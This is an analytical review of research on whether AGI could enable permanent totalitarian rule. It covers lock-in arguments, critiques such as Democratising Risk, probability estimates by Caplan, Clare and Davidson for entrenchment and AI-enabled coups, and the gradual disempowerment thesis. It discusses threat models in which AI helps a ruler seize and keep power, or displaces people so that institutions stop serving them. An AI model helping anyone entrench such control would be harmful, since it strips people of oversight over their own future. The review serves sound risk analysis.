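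Finnveden and colleagues think that the most likely outside threat is an alien civilisation, since it might be just as powerful, but that humanity probably won't meet one for billions of years. The universe will also eventually run out of usable energy. Computer security is a more immediate uncertainty, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that would do only limited damage in a divided one.

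The institution's goals could also conflict. Suppose its founders told it to stay in power, obey the wishes of the population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led most people to want a different government, the institution could not do all three.

### How much the authors claim

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, and admit that they cannot identify and rule out every way values might change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aliens aside, they think stability for trillions of years is more likely than not to be possible, and they would give it at least a 20 per cent chance.

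All of these estimates concern what is possible, not how likely anyone is to do it. The authors acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders could never revise. This is a difficulty for the scenario of a dictator who locks in his wishes, because a ruler who loves power usually wants to be able to change his mind and has little reason to give that up while he lives. He could reserve the right to change the goals himself and have the machines make them permanent when he dies, or he could have himself copied and never give up control.

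Other people might want some permanence for good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all change except through democratic voting or moral reflection. This addresses a problem in Bostrom's case for the singleton, which included no form of stability that would favour good government over bad. But the designers would have to choose such an institution, and the same methods would work equally well for one that voters couldn't change.

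They give several reasons why someone might attempt lock-in. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and gave his monuments names meaning that they would last forever, though his successors demolished many of them. The Nazis spoke of a Thousand-Year Reich. Even a cautious leader might seek more stability after AGI arrives, because machines that think much faster than humans could bring centuries of political upheaval within one lifetime. The first measures might be meant to provide only a few decades of security, but later leaders could easily extend them.

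A society also becomes more likely to end up in a stable state simply as time passes, if it cannot leave such a state once it has entered. If the chance of entering one is a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of doing so within a thousand years is 63 per cent. The calculation does not determine which stable state the society will enter, or whether anyone in it will be free.

### How the ruler gets there

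Most of the argument in *AGI and lock-in* begins after a would-be dictator's hardest step, gaining dominance. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance", perhaps because most of the world's powers have agreed to create it. Fewer than three of the paper's 40 pages discuss whether anyone would build such an institution, and those pages are mainly about motives. They say that getting others to agree would be a much larger obstacle than the cost. They speculate that AI might help, since rivals could jointly design systems to enforce a compromise, but that would lead more readily to a treaty than to a dictatorship.

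Dafoe asks how democracies might fall and names the technologies that could help, but he leaves the sequence of events for others to study. Ord's enforced dystopia is a category of outcome. These works, MacAskill's chapter and the lock-in paper explain much more fully how a future ruler could stay in power than how one would gain it. This lends some support to the framing claim, because they analyze the technology far more than the struggle to control it.

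Unlike the others, Althaus and Baumann explain why cruel people seek power and which conditions favour them, though their examples come from weak or collapsing states, not from a secure democracy with advanced AI. They also call for a more thorough history of how malevolent people have risen to power, to find out which conditions best predict their rise.

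## The charge that the field neglects power, 2021 to 2024

While Ord, MacAskill and others were describing how a tyranny might become permanent, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers at the field's own institutes, argued that the field's way of thinking could help bring one about. They posted their paper, *Democratising Risk*, in 2021, and Open Book Publishers reprinted it in 2024. Scholars of security, the humanities and global justice made related criticisms over the same few years.

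### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp direct their criticism at a set of beliefs that they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines three positions:

- **Transhumanism** sees value in humans becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives.
- **Total utilitarianism** judges actions by the total well-being they produce, so adding happy people makes the world better, whenever and wherever they live.
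- **Strong longtermism** holds that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the far future.

Together these imply that an advanced civilisation spread through space could contain enormous value, that failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe, and that everyone has an overwhelming duty to prevent this.

Cremer and Kemp find much of the pattern in the field's best-known books, including *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future*, though no single text has to fit it completely. In May 2021 they counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, and 24 for one of the few papers to propose a different framework. They call the comparison imperfect, and the paper with 24 citations had been out for only three years.

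Cremer and Kemp argue that these are the values of a small minority. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Of the 760 respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures are weak evidence of what most of the world's people would think of these ideas, and Cremer and Kemp want surveys and public deliberation to find out. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object to a small group treating its own hopes as humanity's potential and then asking everyone else to bear risks for those hopes.

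Ord tries to avoid this problem by leaving "potential" undefined. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is. One of Ord's desired dystopias, for example, is a society that completely renounces further technological progress. Somebody has to judge now whether that would be a catastrophe or a legitimate choice, which is much harder than judging a permanent world dictatorship.

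### From high stakes to emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp's political argument starts from the size of the numbers. They quote a passage in which Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could exist in the future. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. The inputs as Cremer and Kemp report them give an even larger figure:

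0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives

Almost any sacrifice by people now alive looks small next to such a number. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosophers Peter Singer and Phil Torres, who feared that this reasoning could justify nearly anything. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse the field's members of wanting that. They write that Marx did not intend communism to justify brutal dictatorships either, but Stalin and others easily twisted it to do so.

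Cremer and Kemp do not discuss a limit of this calculation. A permanent tyranny would mean losing the same enormous future, so anyone who reasons this way must also count a tiny chance of tyranny as a huge loss. Like Bostrom's Maxipok rule, the reasoning is more dangerous when a measure looks temporary, because the officials who ask for it will probably also estimate how likely it is to end.

History gives some reason to distrust those estimates. Cremer and Kemp use the term "Stomp Reflex" for governments' use of emergency powers to reassert their authority in a crisis. Stronger powers are easier to justify when people are more afraid, and human extinction is among the greatest fears. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also blame the routine use of emergency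 powers for the fall of the Roman Republic and of Weimar Germany. A study they cite found more deaths in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is weaker evidence, because governments that rely on such powers may also be worse at disaster relief for other reasons.

Their best example of a threat concentrating power is nuclear war, which is on the scale that the field studies. The fear of a sudden attack led the United States to accept much more official secrecy and to let the president alone order a launch, an arrangement that has lasted for generations.

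Cremer and Kemp's main example from within the field is Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world. They call extreme policing and widespread surveillance his "preferred solution", which is too strong because the essay made no overall recommendation. But Bostrom went further in a popular version from 2021, telling readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". An aspiring autocrat could quote that sentence unchanged. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that the surveillance would work, because they find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

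Cremer and Kemp are clearly wrong to state in their conclusion that the techno-utopian approach "does not yet consider response risks". Caplan in 2008 and Bostrom in 2013 had both warned that protective measures could lead to tyranny. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's 2013 paper repeatedly, but their main text omits its warning, the two world tyrannies on his 2002 list, and any mention of Caplan.

They knew that the field feared tyranny. They report that Ord's definition covers permanent dystopias, and they warn that scholars who recommend surveillance could help to create "the very dystopias they fear". Their charge is therefore that the field could contribute to tyranny, not that it overlooks the danger. A warning in an earlier paper does not refute that charge if later recommendations ignore it. Bostrom's record is mixed, because he repeated the warning in 2019 but offered only tentative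 safeguards.

### Who decides which risks to take

Cremer and Kemp also make the framing claim, basing it on how the field talks about stopping technology. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that if development does not cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability. Other writers argue that military and economic competition selects any technology that gives a strong strategic advantage. On either view, dangerous inventions will arrive whatever anyone decides, so people can at most develop the protective ones first. Cremer and Kemp point out that if this were true, humanity would already be in the kind of lock-in the field fears.

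Their counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research. This example shows that restraint is sometimes possible, and it supports the complaint that the field gave bans and moratoriums too little thought. But one treaty about a weapon of doubtful value cannot show that states would give up a decisive one.

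The claim that the field "rarely examines the drivers" of risk is harder to judge. Bostrom and Dafoe had both described dangerous races between rivals, but "rarely" seems fair for the texts Cremer and Kemp had in mind.

Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist in the sense used by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines an elite as a group with decision-making powers whose membership would be unlikely to result from a random draw of the population. They apply the label to scholars who write papers and do not govern anyone because, they argue, these scholars deliberately seek influence and have begun to get it. A report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord while serving as Britain's prime minister. This influence is real, but it falls well short of the decision-making powers in Landemore's definition.

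As a remedy, they want many more people to judge which risks are worth taking. They want the field to recruit people with different values and backgrounds, flatten its institutions and avoid conflicts of interest. The field's policy recommendations would go to deliberative assemblies and need approval from a wider group of ordinary citizens.

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for this. First, people whose future is at stake have a claim to help choose it. Second, diverse groups may judge better. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work and computer simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beat a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. Third, voters may restrain extreme measures. Democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, and surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons.

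The third reason matters most for preventing tyranny, but the history Cremer and Kemp cite counts against it. An elected legislature passed the Patriot Act, and Bostrom expects that voters would demand much harsher measures after the destruction of a few cities. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a vote taken in the weeks after an attack is very different from the slow deliberation they propose, and that an assembly could set limits before a crisis. This is plausible but untested. The citizens' assemblies they cite advised governments on climate policy, and none had to refuse a frightened public's demand for emergency powers.

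Even so, Cremer and Kemp's proposal would spread authority more widely, and they were members of the field when they made it. According to the complicity claim, the field's remedies do not spread authority in this way.

### How the field received the criticism

In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) gives her account of why she and Kemp wrote the paper. By 2021, they saw no sense in much of the methodology of a field "funded, populated, and driven by" effective altruists. They hoped criticism would make room for other approaches. Cremer had come to find it exhausting to disagree with the movement's core assumptions. She also argues that institutions have barriers to restrain favours and bias, and that passing the movement's ideas across them eventually damages rigour and fairness.

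*Democratising Risk* lists some of the funding behind its authors' employers. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's centre at Cambridge, and Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. Cremer's institute at Oxford had received money from Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. None of this shows that a donor discouraged criticism.

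Effective altruists have since argued about how their movement treats its critics. One defender called it unusually open to criticism, set aside the dispute over Cremer and Kemp as controversial, and asked for other cases in which critics had suffered serious consequences. Opponents answered that there will be few such cases because fear keeps people from publishing this kind of criticism. If they are right, published work cannot settle the question. They also said that a well-known insider is poorly placed to notice the problem.

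The paper was published, and it includes thanks to almost two dozen reviewers for their suggestions. This is evidence against the idea that the field suppressed it, but does not show what consequences, if any, its authors faced for the criticism. The dispute over openness also has no bearing on whether fear of extinction would help an autocrat.

### Emergency measures in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry approach that question through security studies. They respond to Nathan Sears (2020), who proposed a policy of "existential security" in an essay of that name. Governments usually treat security as the protection of the state. Sears thought this could worsen threats to all humanity, so he proposed protecting humankind instead.

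Sears drew on securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed. In this theory, calling something a security issue is a political act. A speaker claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary politics cannot protect it. If the audience accepts the claim, it becomes legitimate for a government to take measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as detaining people without trial or ruling by decree.

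Hobson and Corry see three problems with applying this to humanity as a whole. First, someone has to speak for humanity, but while a state has a government, however bad, nobody holds an office that represents the species. Second, people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation in the past often excluded those they called savages. Third, talk of one endangered humanity hides the fact that some people produce far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

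The second problem is that the field deals mostly with risks, while the theory was about threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk is a condition that might make some harm possible later. There are always more such conditions, so a government that treats each one as an emergency will always have a reason for exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry give Bostrom's vulnerable world as an example, because the danger in it is the possibility that someone will invent a dangerous technology.

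The third concerns the institutions that would protect humanity. Modern ideas of security developed during and after the Second World War around sovereign states, which kept secrets and divided the world into friends and enemies. Hobson and Corry doubt that anyone can apply these ideas to the whole planet without a sovereign. They draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who held that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. By that definition, whoever decides what humanity is and how to save it would be sovereign. The strongest existing states could claim that role without a formal world government.

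This is the most general form of the complicity claim, and it resembles Caplan's warning about exaggerated fears of doomsday, though Hobson and Corry do not cite him. They cite Bostrom's papers of 2002, 2013 and 2019 for his definitions and his surveillance proposal, but do not mention the tyrannies he describes or his warnings.

They present the danger as a possibility and leave open whether existential security would produce necessary collective action instead. Their evidence comes from older security politics. They describe only one recent government action, a series of meetings in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and leaders of the AI industry. Those meetings show that the idea had reached powerful people, but not that it had led to emergency powers.

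Other scholars defended Sears's project without answering these objections directly. In the same issue of *Global Policy*, Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, sympathetically explained why Sears thought the old ways of measuring power were outdated. Sears believed that people should judge which states are great powers by asking "who can destroy the world?" Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the danger of nuclear war already puts humanity in an emergency, which the present international order has failed to address. These arguments suggest a reply to Hobson and Corry, which is that if nobody acts in humanity's name, the decisions stay with the few governments that already have the weapons. This is a good reply, but it does not explain how to restrain whoever acts.

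### An objection drawn from Hannah Arendt

*Calamity Theory* makes a more philosophical objection to the search for complete safety. Its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, draws on Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who studied Nazi and Soviet rule. She argued that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself" and that the concentration camps were laboratories for it.

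The chapter concludes from this that people will always be dangerous to one another, because they disagree and no political system can make them all renounce violence. Removing the danger permanently would require making people predictable and controllable, which would abolish politics. It traces the origin of genocide to such attempts. Arendt's alternative was to build durable public institutions and shared long-term goods, which reduce the danger but do not end it.

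The chapter applies this to the field's concern with individuals who might use a powerful technology to kill everyone. Torres's list of dangerous people includes dictators, misanthropes, "ecoterrorists" and believers in redemptive violence. The chapter objects that anyone with a grudge against humanity then becomes a target for preventive action, although many people say apocalyptic things without intending to act. It adds that several authorities might each declare a different emergency and pursue their own suspects outside the law.

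Arendt's argument is strong against the most ambitious remedies, such as changing human motives or watching everyone forever. It is much weaker against background checks at a laboratory, which don't try to change human nature. The historical claim is also too sweeping, because perpetrators of genocide have usually acted in the name of a race, a nation or a class, and few were trying to protect humanity from extinction.

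The chapter also comes close to the absence claim. It says that the field's members do not lead research into the recent rise of white nationalism and authoritarianism, and that they ignore the large literature on genocide. Bostrom noted in 2013 that the Scopus database listed 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on human extinction. A similar search for the chapter in March 2020 found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide, so scholars had studied genocide extensively. Bostrom's 2002 bibliography appears to contain no study of a dictatorship, so the criticism of his reading is fair.

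The chapter misreads what Bostrom's essay says about tyranny. It reduces his existential risks to extinction and anything that stops humanity from reaching a transhuman condition. His repressive totalitarian regime fits neither group, because its society is already posthuman. The chapter also explains his category of "shrieks" without mentioning the regime. It notes that Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, but not that the book ends with Caplan's chapter. Caplan's view that totalitarian governments killed mostly to remake human nature is very close to Arendt's.

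### Injustice as a cause of catastrophe

The last of these critics wrote for one of the field's own institutes. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees had asked how individuals might cause a global disaster by accident ("error") or on purpose ("terror"). CSER's *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2020), an announcement for a panel at the Cambridge centre, proposed global injustice as a driver of risk that lies between the two. It suggested that inequality and discrimination affect how people perceive risks, who can respond and what incentives they have.

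Natalie Jones (2023) developed the theme in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, a chapter that examines political, economic, social and legal systems, with climate change as its case study. The case supports this approach because the people who gain most from burning fuel are often not those who lose their crops or homes. The people best able to reduce the danger therefore have the least reason to hurry, and it can persist without anyone making a mistake or intending harm. Beard (2023), summing up in the same book, credits the chapter with showing that present injustice is an important cause of global risk.

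This is the framing claim, that the field should treat unequal power as a present cause of catastrophe. The chapter is also evidence against that claim, at least for Cambridge from 2020 onwards, because the centre hosted the discussion and then included it in the book marking its tenth anniversary.

That book, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues, shows that some of the criticism was having an effect. Its introduction suggests separating extinction risk from existential risk, as Cremer and Kemp had proposed, and adds that Bostrom's definition depends on assumptions about which futures are desirable. Kemp contributed a chapter on ecological breakdown. In the preface, Rees asks how to balance privacy, security and freedom when a small group could devastate the world. But none of the book's ten chapter titles mentions tyranny or totalitarianism. Even where the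 field had listened to its critics, it wrote about unequal power mainly as a cause of disasters and paid little attention to permanent rule by a few as a disaster in itself.

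## How likely is permanent totalitarianism? The 2024 estimate and its rivals

Most writers who described a permanent tyranny did not say how probable they thought it was. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. In the first version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Hilton (2022) called the risk "much lower" because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate covered any such government that lasted a thousand years, and Hilton gave no number, so readers could not tell how far the two disagreed about the odds and how far they were judging different events.

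Stephen Clare rewrote the profile at much greater length in 2024, and 80,000 Hours kept the title. His version contains a short calculation covering roughly the next century.

### Three stages and four routes

Clare divides the path to stable totalitarianism into three stages. A totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely.

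Clare thinks the first stage needs little argument, since such regimes exist now and the world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago. The second stage has no precedent. The British Empire at its peak held about a quarter of the world's land and people, and the Mongols ruled about 30 per cent of its people. Communist governments ruled a third of humanity in the mid-1980s, but there were many of them, and some were enemies. Clare notes that hardly anyone has tried to conquer a large territory in the past 50 years, though he takes little comfort from this after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A state with far better AI than its rivals might not need to fight, because it could threaten them into handing over critical systems. On the third stage, he argues that AI could counter the forces that ended earlier regimes, namely foreign rivals, internal resistance and succession.

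He then describes four ways this could happen. A totalitarian government might build AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an equal. Countries might give international institutions more power to manage shared dangers, and totalitarians might capture those institutions, as Caplan feared. A leader in a democracy might use AI to disable its institutions. Or a regime might make itself permanent in one large country while the rest of the world stayed free. That regime could buy, copy or steal the technology rather than invent it.

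### One in 320

Clare puts the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible at 25 per cent. He gives another 25 per cent to the chance that a leader or group tries it, and 5 per cent to the chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

This is about 0.31 per cent, or 1 in 320. Clare rounds it to 0.3 per cent, "or about 1 in 330", and says he is very unsure of all three inputs.

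Clare sets the last input low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore assumes that people will work to prevent the outcome, and anyone who took the low number as a reason to ignore the problem would make it less accurate. Clare recognises this and suggests that readers might work on the problem partly to ensure that the resistance happens.

The calculation also fits the four routes badly. Its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. If "rivals" means foreign ones, as is natural to assume, the estimate leaves out regimes that only want to keep control of their own country, since they would not need that advantage. Yet Clare writes that taking over a single powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

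### A hundredfold revision

An earlier version of the profile put the risk at about 1 in 30,000. David Althaus, who had co-written the essay on malevolent leaders, responded to that version. Another reader copied out its calculation, which had different steps and lower numbers than the later one.

| Step | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%: someone invents AI that gives its controller a decisive edge | 25%: technology makes entrenchment possible |
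| 2 | 3%: a totalitarian state has it first, or the first state to have it becomes totalitarian | 25%: a leader or group tries to entrench their rule |
| 3 | 1%: the state can use it to entrench its rule for ever | 5%: they gain a decisive advantage and entrench their rule |
| Result | 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000 | 0.31%, or 1 in 320 |

The estimate rose by a factor of about 104. The second step contributed most to the increase, growing more than eightfold, because the question changed from whether a totalitarian state would win a race to whether anyone would try. The decisive advantage is now part of the last step instead of the first. The earlier version asked whether the AI would appear "at some point", while the revised one covers only about a century, which should have lowered the estimate.

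The reader who copied out the old calculation had asked whether the regime needed a decisive edge at the start, whether it might begin as a democracy or a corporation, and what justified the 1 per cent. The revised text allows for a democracy that becomes totalitarian and for a regime that gets the technology second. 80,000 Hours announced that it had updated the profile in response to feedback, so questions like these probably had some effect on the revision.

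These corrections were reasonable, but they also show how weakly the evidence constrains the answer. In *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter about the profile, Clare described the chance as "much less than 1%", which fits 1 in 33,000 better than 1 in 320.

### What moves the number

The estimate multiplies its steps, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. The first two cap the risk at 6.25 per cent, which it would reach only if every attempt succeeded.

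| Possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| 25% | 90% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 90% | 5% | 3.6% |

In the third row, only the chance of success changes. It would have to be four in five for the estimate to reach 5 per cent, the figure Caplan gave for a thousand years. Few people would claim that would-be eternal dictators would succeed that often.

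The last two rows are easier to believe. Autocrats are common, and Clare himself notes that Kim Il-Sung took transfusions of young people's blood to prolong his life. If permanent rule became technically possible, a 75 per cent chance that nobody would attempt it seems too high. A fair reply is that most rulers want to stay in power, but few want to fix a set of goals for ever. Finnveden and colleagues argued that human-level AI would be enough to make very long stability possible. Anyone who accepts that and expects such AI this century should put the first input well above 25 per cent.

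Whether the three inputs are independent matters less than it first appears. The multiplication is valid for dependent events if each input is an estimate given the steps before it:

P(permanent tyranny) = P(possible) × P(attempt, given possible) × P(success, given attempt)

Clare describes his 5 per cent as the chance of success if entrenchment is possible and someone tries. But people may estimate each step separately and forget that the steps are connected. Suppose that, if entrenchment becomes possible, it is equally likely to be easy or hard. In the easy case, there is a 45 per cent chance of an attempt and a 9 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. In the hard case, the figures are 5 per cent and 1 per cent. The averages match Clare's inputs of 25 and 5 per cent, but attempts are concentrated where they are more likely to work, so the overall risk is 0.51 per cent instead of 0.31.

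Dependence can also lower the risk. A technology that obviously made permanent rule easy would alarm other governments early, and they might prepare.

It is also unclear whether the 5 per cent applies to one attempt or to all attempts in a century. If it applies to one, five independent attempts would have a combined chance of about 23 per cent, close to the figure in the second row of the table.

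### How far Clare and Caplan disagree

If Caplan's risk were the same in every century, his 5 per cent over a thousand years would come to about 0.5 per cent a century:

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051

Clare's revised estimate is about three-fifths of that, whereas his earlier one was about 170 times lower. The revised figure is 0.31 per cent a century, or 3.1 per cent over ten centuries. The two men's estimates are now similar, but they are for different events.

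Caplan's definition requires a world government that lasts at least a thousand years. Clare's also includes a regime that dominates only a substantial part of the world, but the regime must last indefinitely. Because Caplan's is stricter about extent and Clare's about duration, neither event is a subset of the other.

Caplan and Clare also expect different causes. Caplan was thinking of a gradual union of states and gave little weight to conquest through AI, whereas Clare thinks that most plausible routes, and possibly all, depend on advanced AI. Someone who finds both accounts convincing has reason to give a higher estimate than either man, because Caplan's 5 per cent includes very little of the AI risk that makes up most of Clare's estimate.

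Caplan probably did not think the risk was constant either. When he repeated his estimate in a post on Econlib (2008), he remarked that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million lifetime threat, and he told readers not to fear for their own futures. At a constant rate, 5 per cent over a thousand years means about 0.26 per cent over the next 50, or some 2,600 in a million. His calm makes more sense if he placed most of the risk in later centuries, after the world had had time to unite. His figure for the century that Clare considers would then be well below 0.5 per cent, and perhaps below Clare's.

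Ord's test for an existential catastrophe differs from both definitions. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quoted in the 2022 profile, he writes that a dystopia need not be inescapable or last for millions of years to qualify, because the test is whether humanity still has its potential when the regime ends. A tyranny that lasted 1,500 years and left a healthy civilisation behind would meet Caplan's condition, but Ord would class it as a dark age. If a tyranny left people too weak to recover, it would be existential by Ord's test even if it lasted only 300 years, too short to meet Caplan's condition.

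### Tyranny over part of the future

Althaus agreed with Clare that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future, but objected that it could do enormous harm with a smaller share. He thought there might be a more than 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would hold a non-trivial share of the future indefinitely and cause suffering on a vast scale, though he added that he had not thought about it much.

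Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that such a regime permanently controls a fifth of humanity's future and makes that fifth worthless. The expected loss is 0.2 per cent of the future's value, nearly two-thirds of the loss from a 0.31 per cent chance of losing everything. If the regime tortured people because it thought they deserved it, its share would be worse than worthless and the loss would be greater.

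Althaus noted that autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of world output. Extrapolating from that figure would give them the same share of the future, assuming that they never reform. He rightly called this extrapolation naive. In the democracy data that Clare cites, every country before 1849 counts as autocratic, so the same method applied then would have given autocracy the whole future. Most autocracies are also not totalitarian, and Althaus accepted that most people in China are probably doing fairly well.

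Althaus also objected to Clare's claim that nearly every country has a strong incentive to stop a totalitarian superpower. He argued that autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and he saw a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Another reader answered that these governments share no ideology and would probably fall out once they had no common opponent, as the Allies did after 1945. Althaus replied that hatred of Western democracy might hold them together as long as Western democracies remained influential.

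Clare has the better argument about world domination. Russia's rulers may welcome a strong partner against the West, but permanent Chinese supremacy would end their independence. Althaus's point is much stronger when applied to the route in which one country is lost. A regime that entrenches itself at home threatens its neighbours less, and they may decide that freeing its people is not worth a war or a breach of sovereignty. Many free countries have lived beside a tyranny for decades.

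Althaus also gave a reason to think that someone would want permanent rule. He suggested that some fanatics might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil and use very capable AI to make the world fit those beliefs. Many people instead expect believers with access to such AI to abandon ideas that turn out to be false. In a pilot survey, Althaus found that 22 per cent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. This is weak evidence about what a ruler would do, because people who agree with a statement may not act on it.

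A reader of the announcement by 80,000 Hours objected that the definition of totalitarianism might not cover a state that gave some freedom to millions of people while mistreating 95 per cent of humanity. An estimate of the probability of totalitarianism could therefore leave out the risk of such a state.

### What other estimates measure

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett came close to asking AI researchers about tyranny. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median for each of the five scenarios, including deliberate misuse outside war, was between 10 and 12.5 per cent.

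These figures are conditional on a catastrophe having happened. Someone who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and gave misuse a tenth of that, would arrive at 1 per cent for misuse. That would still not be an estimate for tyranny, because misuse could include a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and a respondent worried about dictators might have put some of the probability under "other". The respondents also disagreed widely. Each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one of them, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* separates the possibilities more usefully, listing totalitarianism, war and a gradual decay of civilisation as different classes.

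A newer figure concerns the seizure of power. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought (not the Davidson who wrote *Extinctiopolitics*), discussed his estimates for the next five and 30 years on a podcast in July 2025, according to the programme page for Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). Nathan Labenz, who rebroadcast the interview as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, summarises the 30-year estimate as roughly a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup, against perhaps 2 per cent without AI. The 2 per cent presumably refers to a powerful and stable country, since coups are common worldwide.

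| Who | What the number measures | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government that lasts at least 1,000 years | It emerges within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Ord | Other human-made risks, presumably including all dystopias | 100 years | 2% |
| Clare, revised | A regime that gains a decisive advantage and entrenches itself indefinitely | About 100 years | 0.31% |
| Althaus | A regime that permanently controls a non-trivial share of the future | No limit | Perhaps over 1% |
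| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Misuse outside war, if AI has caused an existential catastrophe | No limit | 10 to 12.5% |
| Davidson, as Labenz reports | An AI-enabled coup, however long the new rulers last | 30 years | About 10% |

Davidson's 10 per cent chance of a coup is more than 30 times Clare's 0.31 per cent, but the two estimates are compatible. They would match if one coup in 32 led to permanent domination. Applying Clare's 5 per cent success rate to Davidson's estimate gives slightly more, 0.5 per cent within 30 years. That rate includes overcoming foreign rivals, whom the winner of a coup in one country would still have to face.

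## Gradual disempowerment, 2025 to 2026

Caplan, Clare and Davidson all estimated the chance that some ruler or group takes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone setting out to take it. In this account, AI systems gradually replace people as workers, artists, officials and soldiers because each replacement is cheaper or better. Institutions that no longer need people then have less reason to serve them. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and his five co-authors think that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future in this way, which would be an existential catastrophe.

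### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and governments give most people a good part of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does this, and they apply the word to societies as well as machines. They argue that two forces stop present institutions from drifting too far from what people want, though they do not claim that these institutions are fair. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, protesting or boycotting a company. The other is dependence on people, since companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideologies need believers. All of them must therefore keep enough people alive, capable and willing to take part.

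Dependence on human effort may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Past regimes seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still needed people's work and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI that can do what people do would remove this limit. It would also make deliberate action less effective, since an employer with machines could ignore a strike and a company would lose little from a boycott by people with no income.

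### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. People therefore decide most of what the economy produces, with money they mostly earn by working. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas provide a customer with coffee without needing to care about him. He can buy it because his own work is useful to someone and earns him money.

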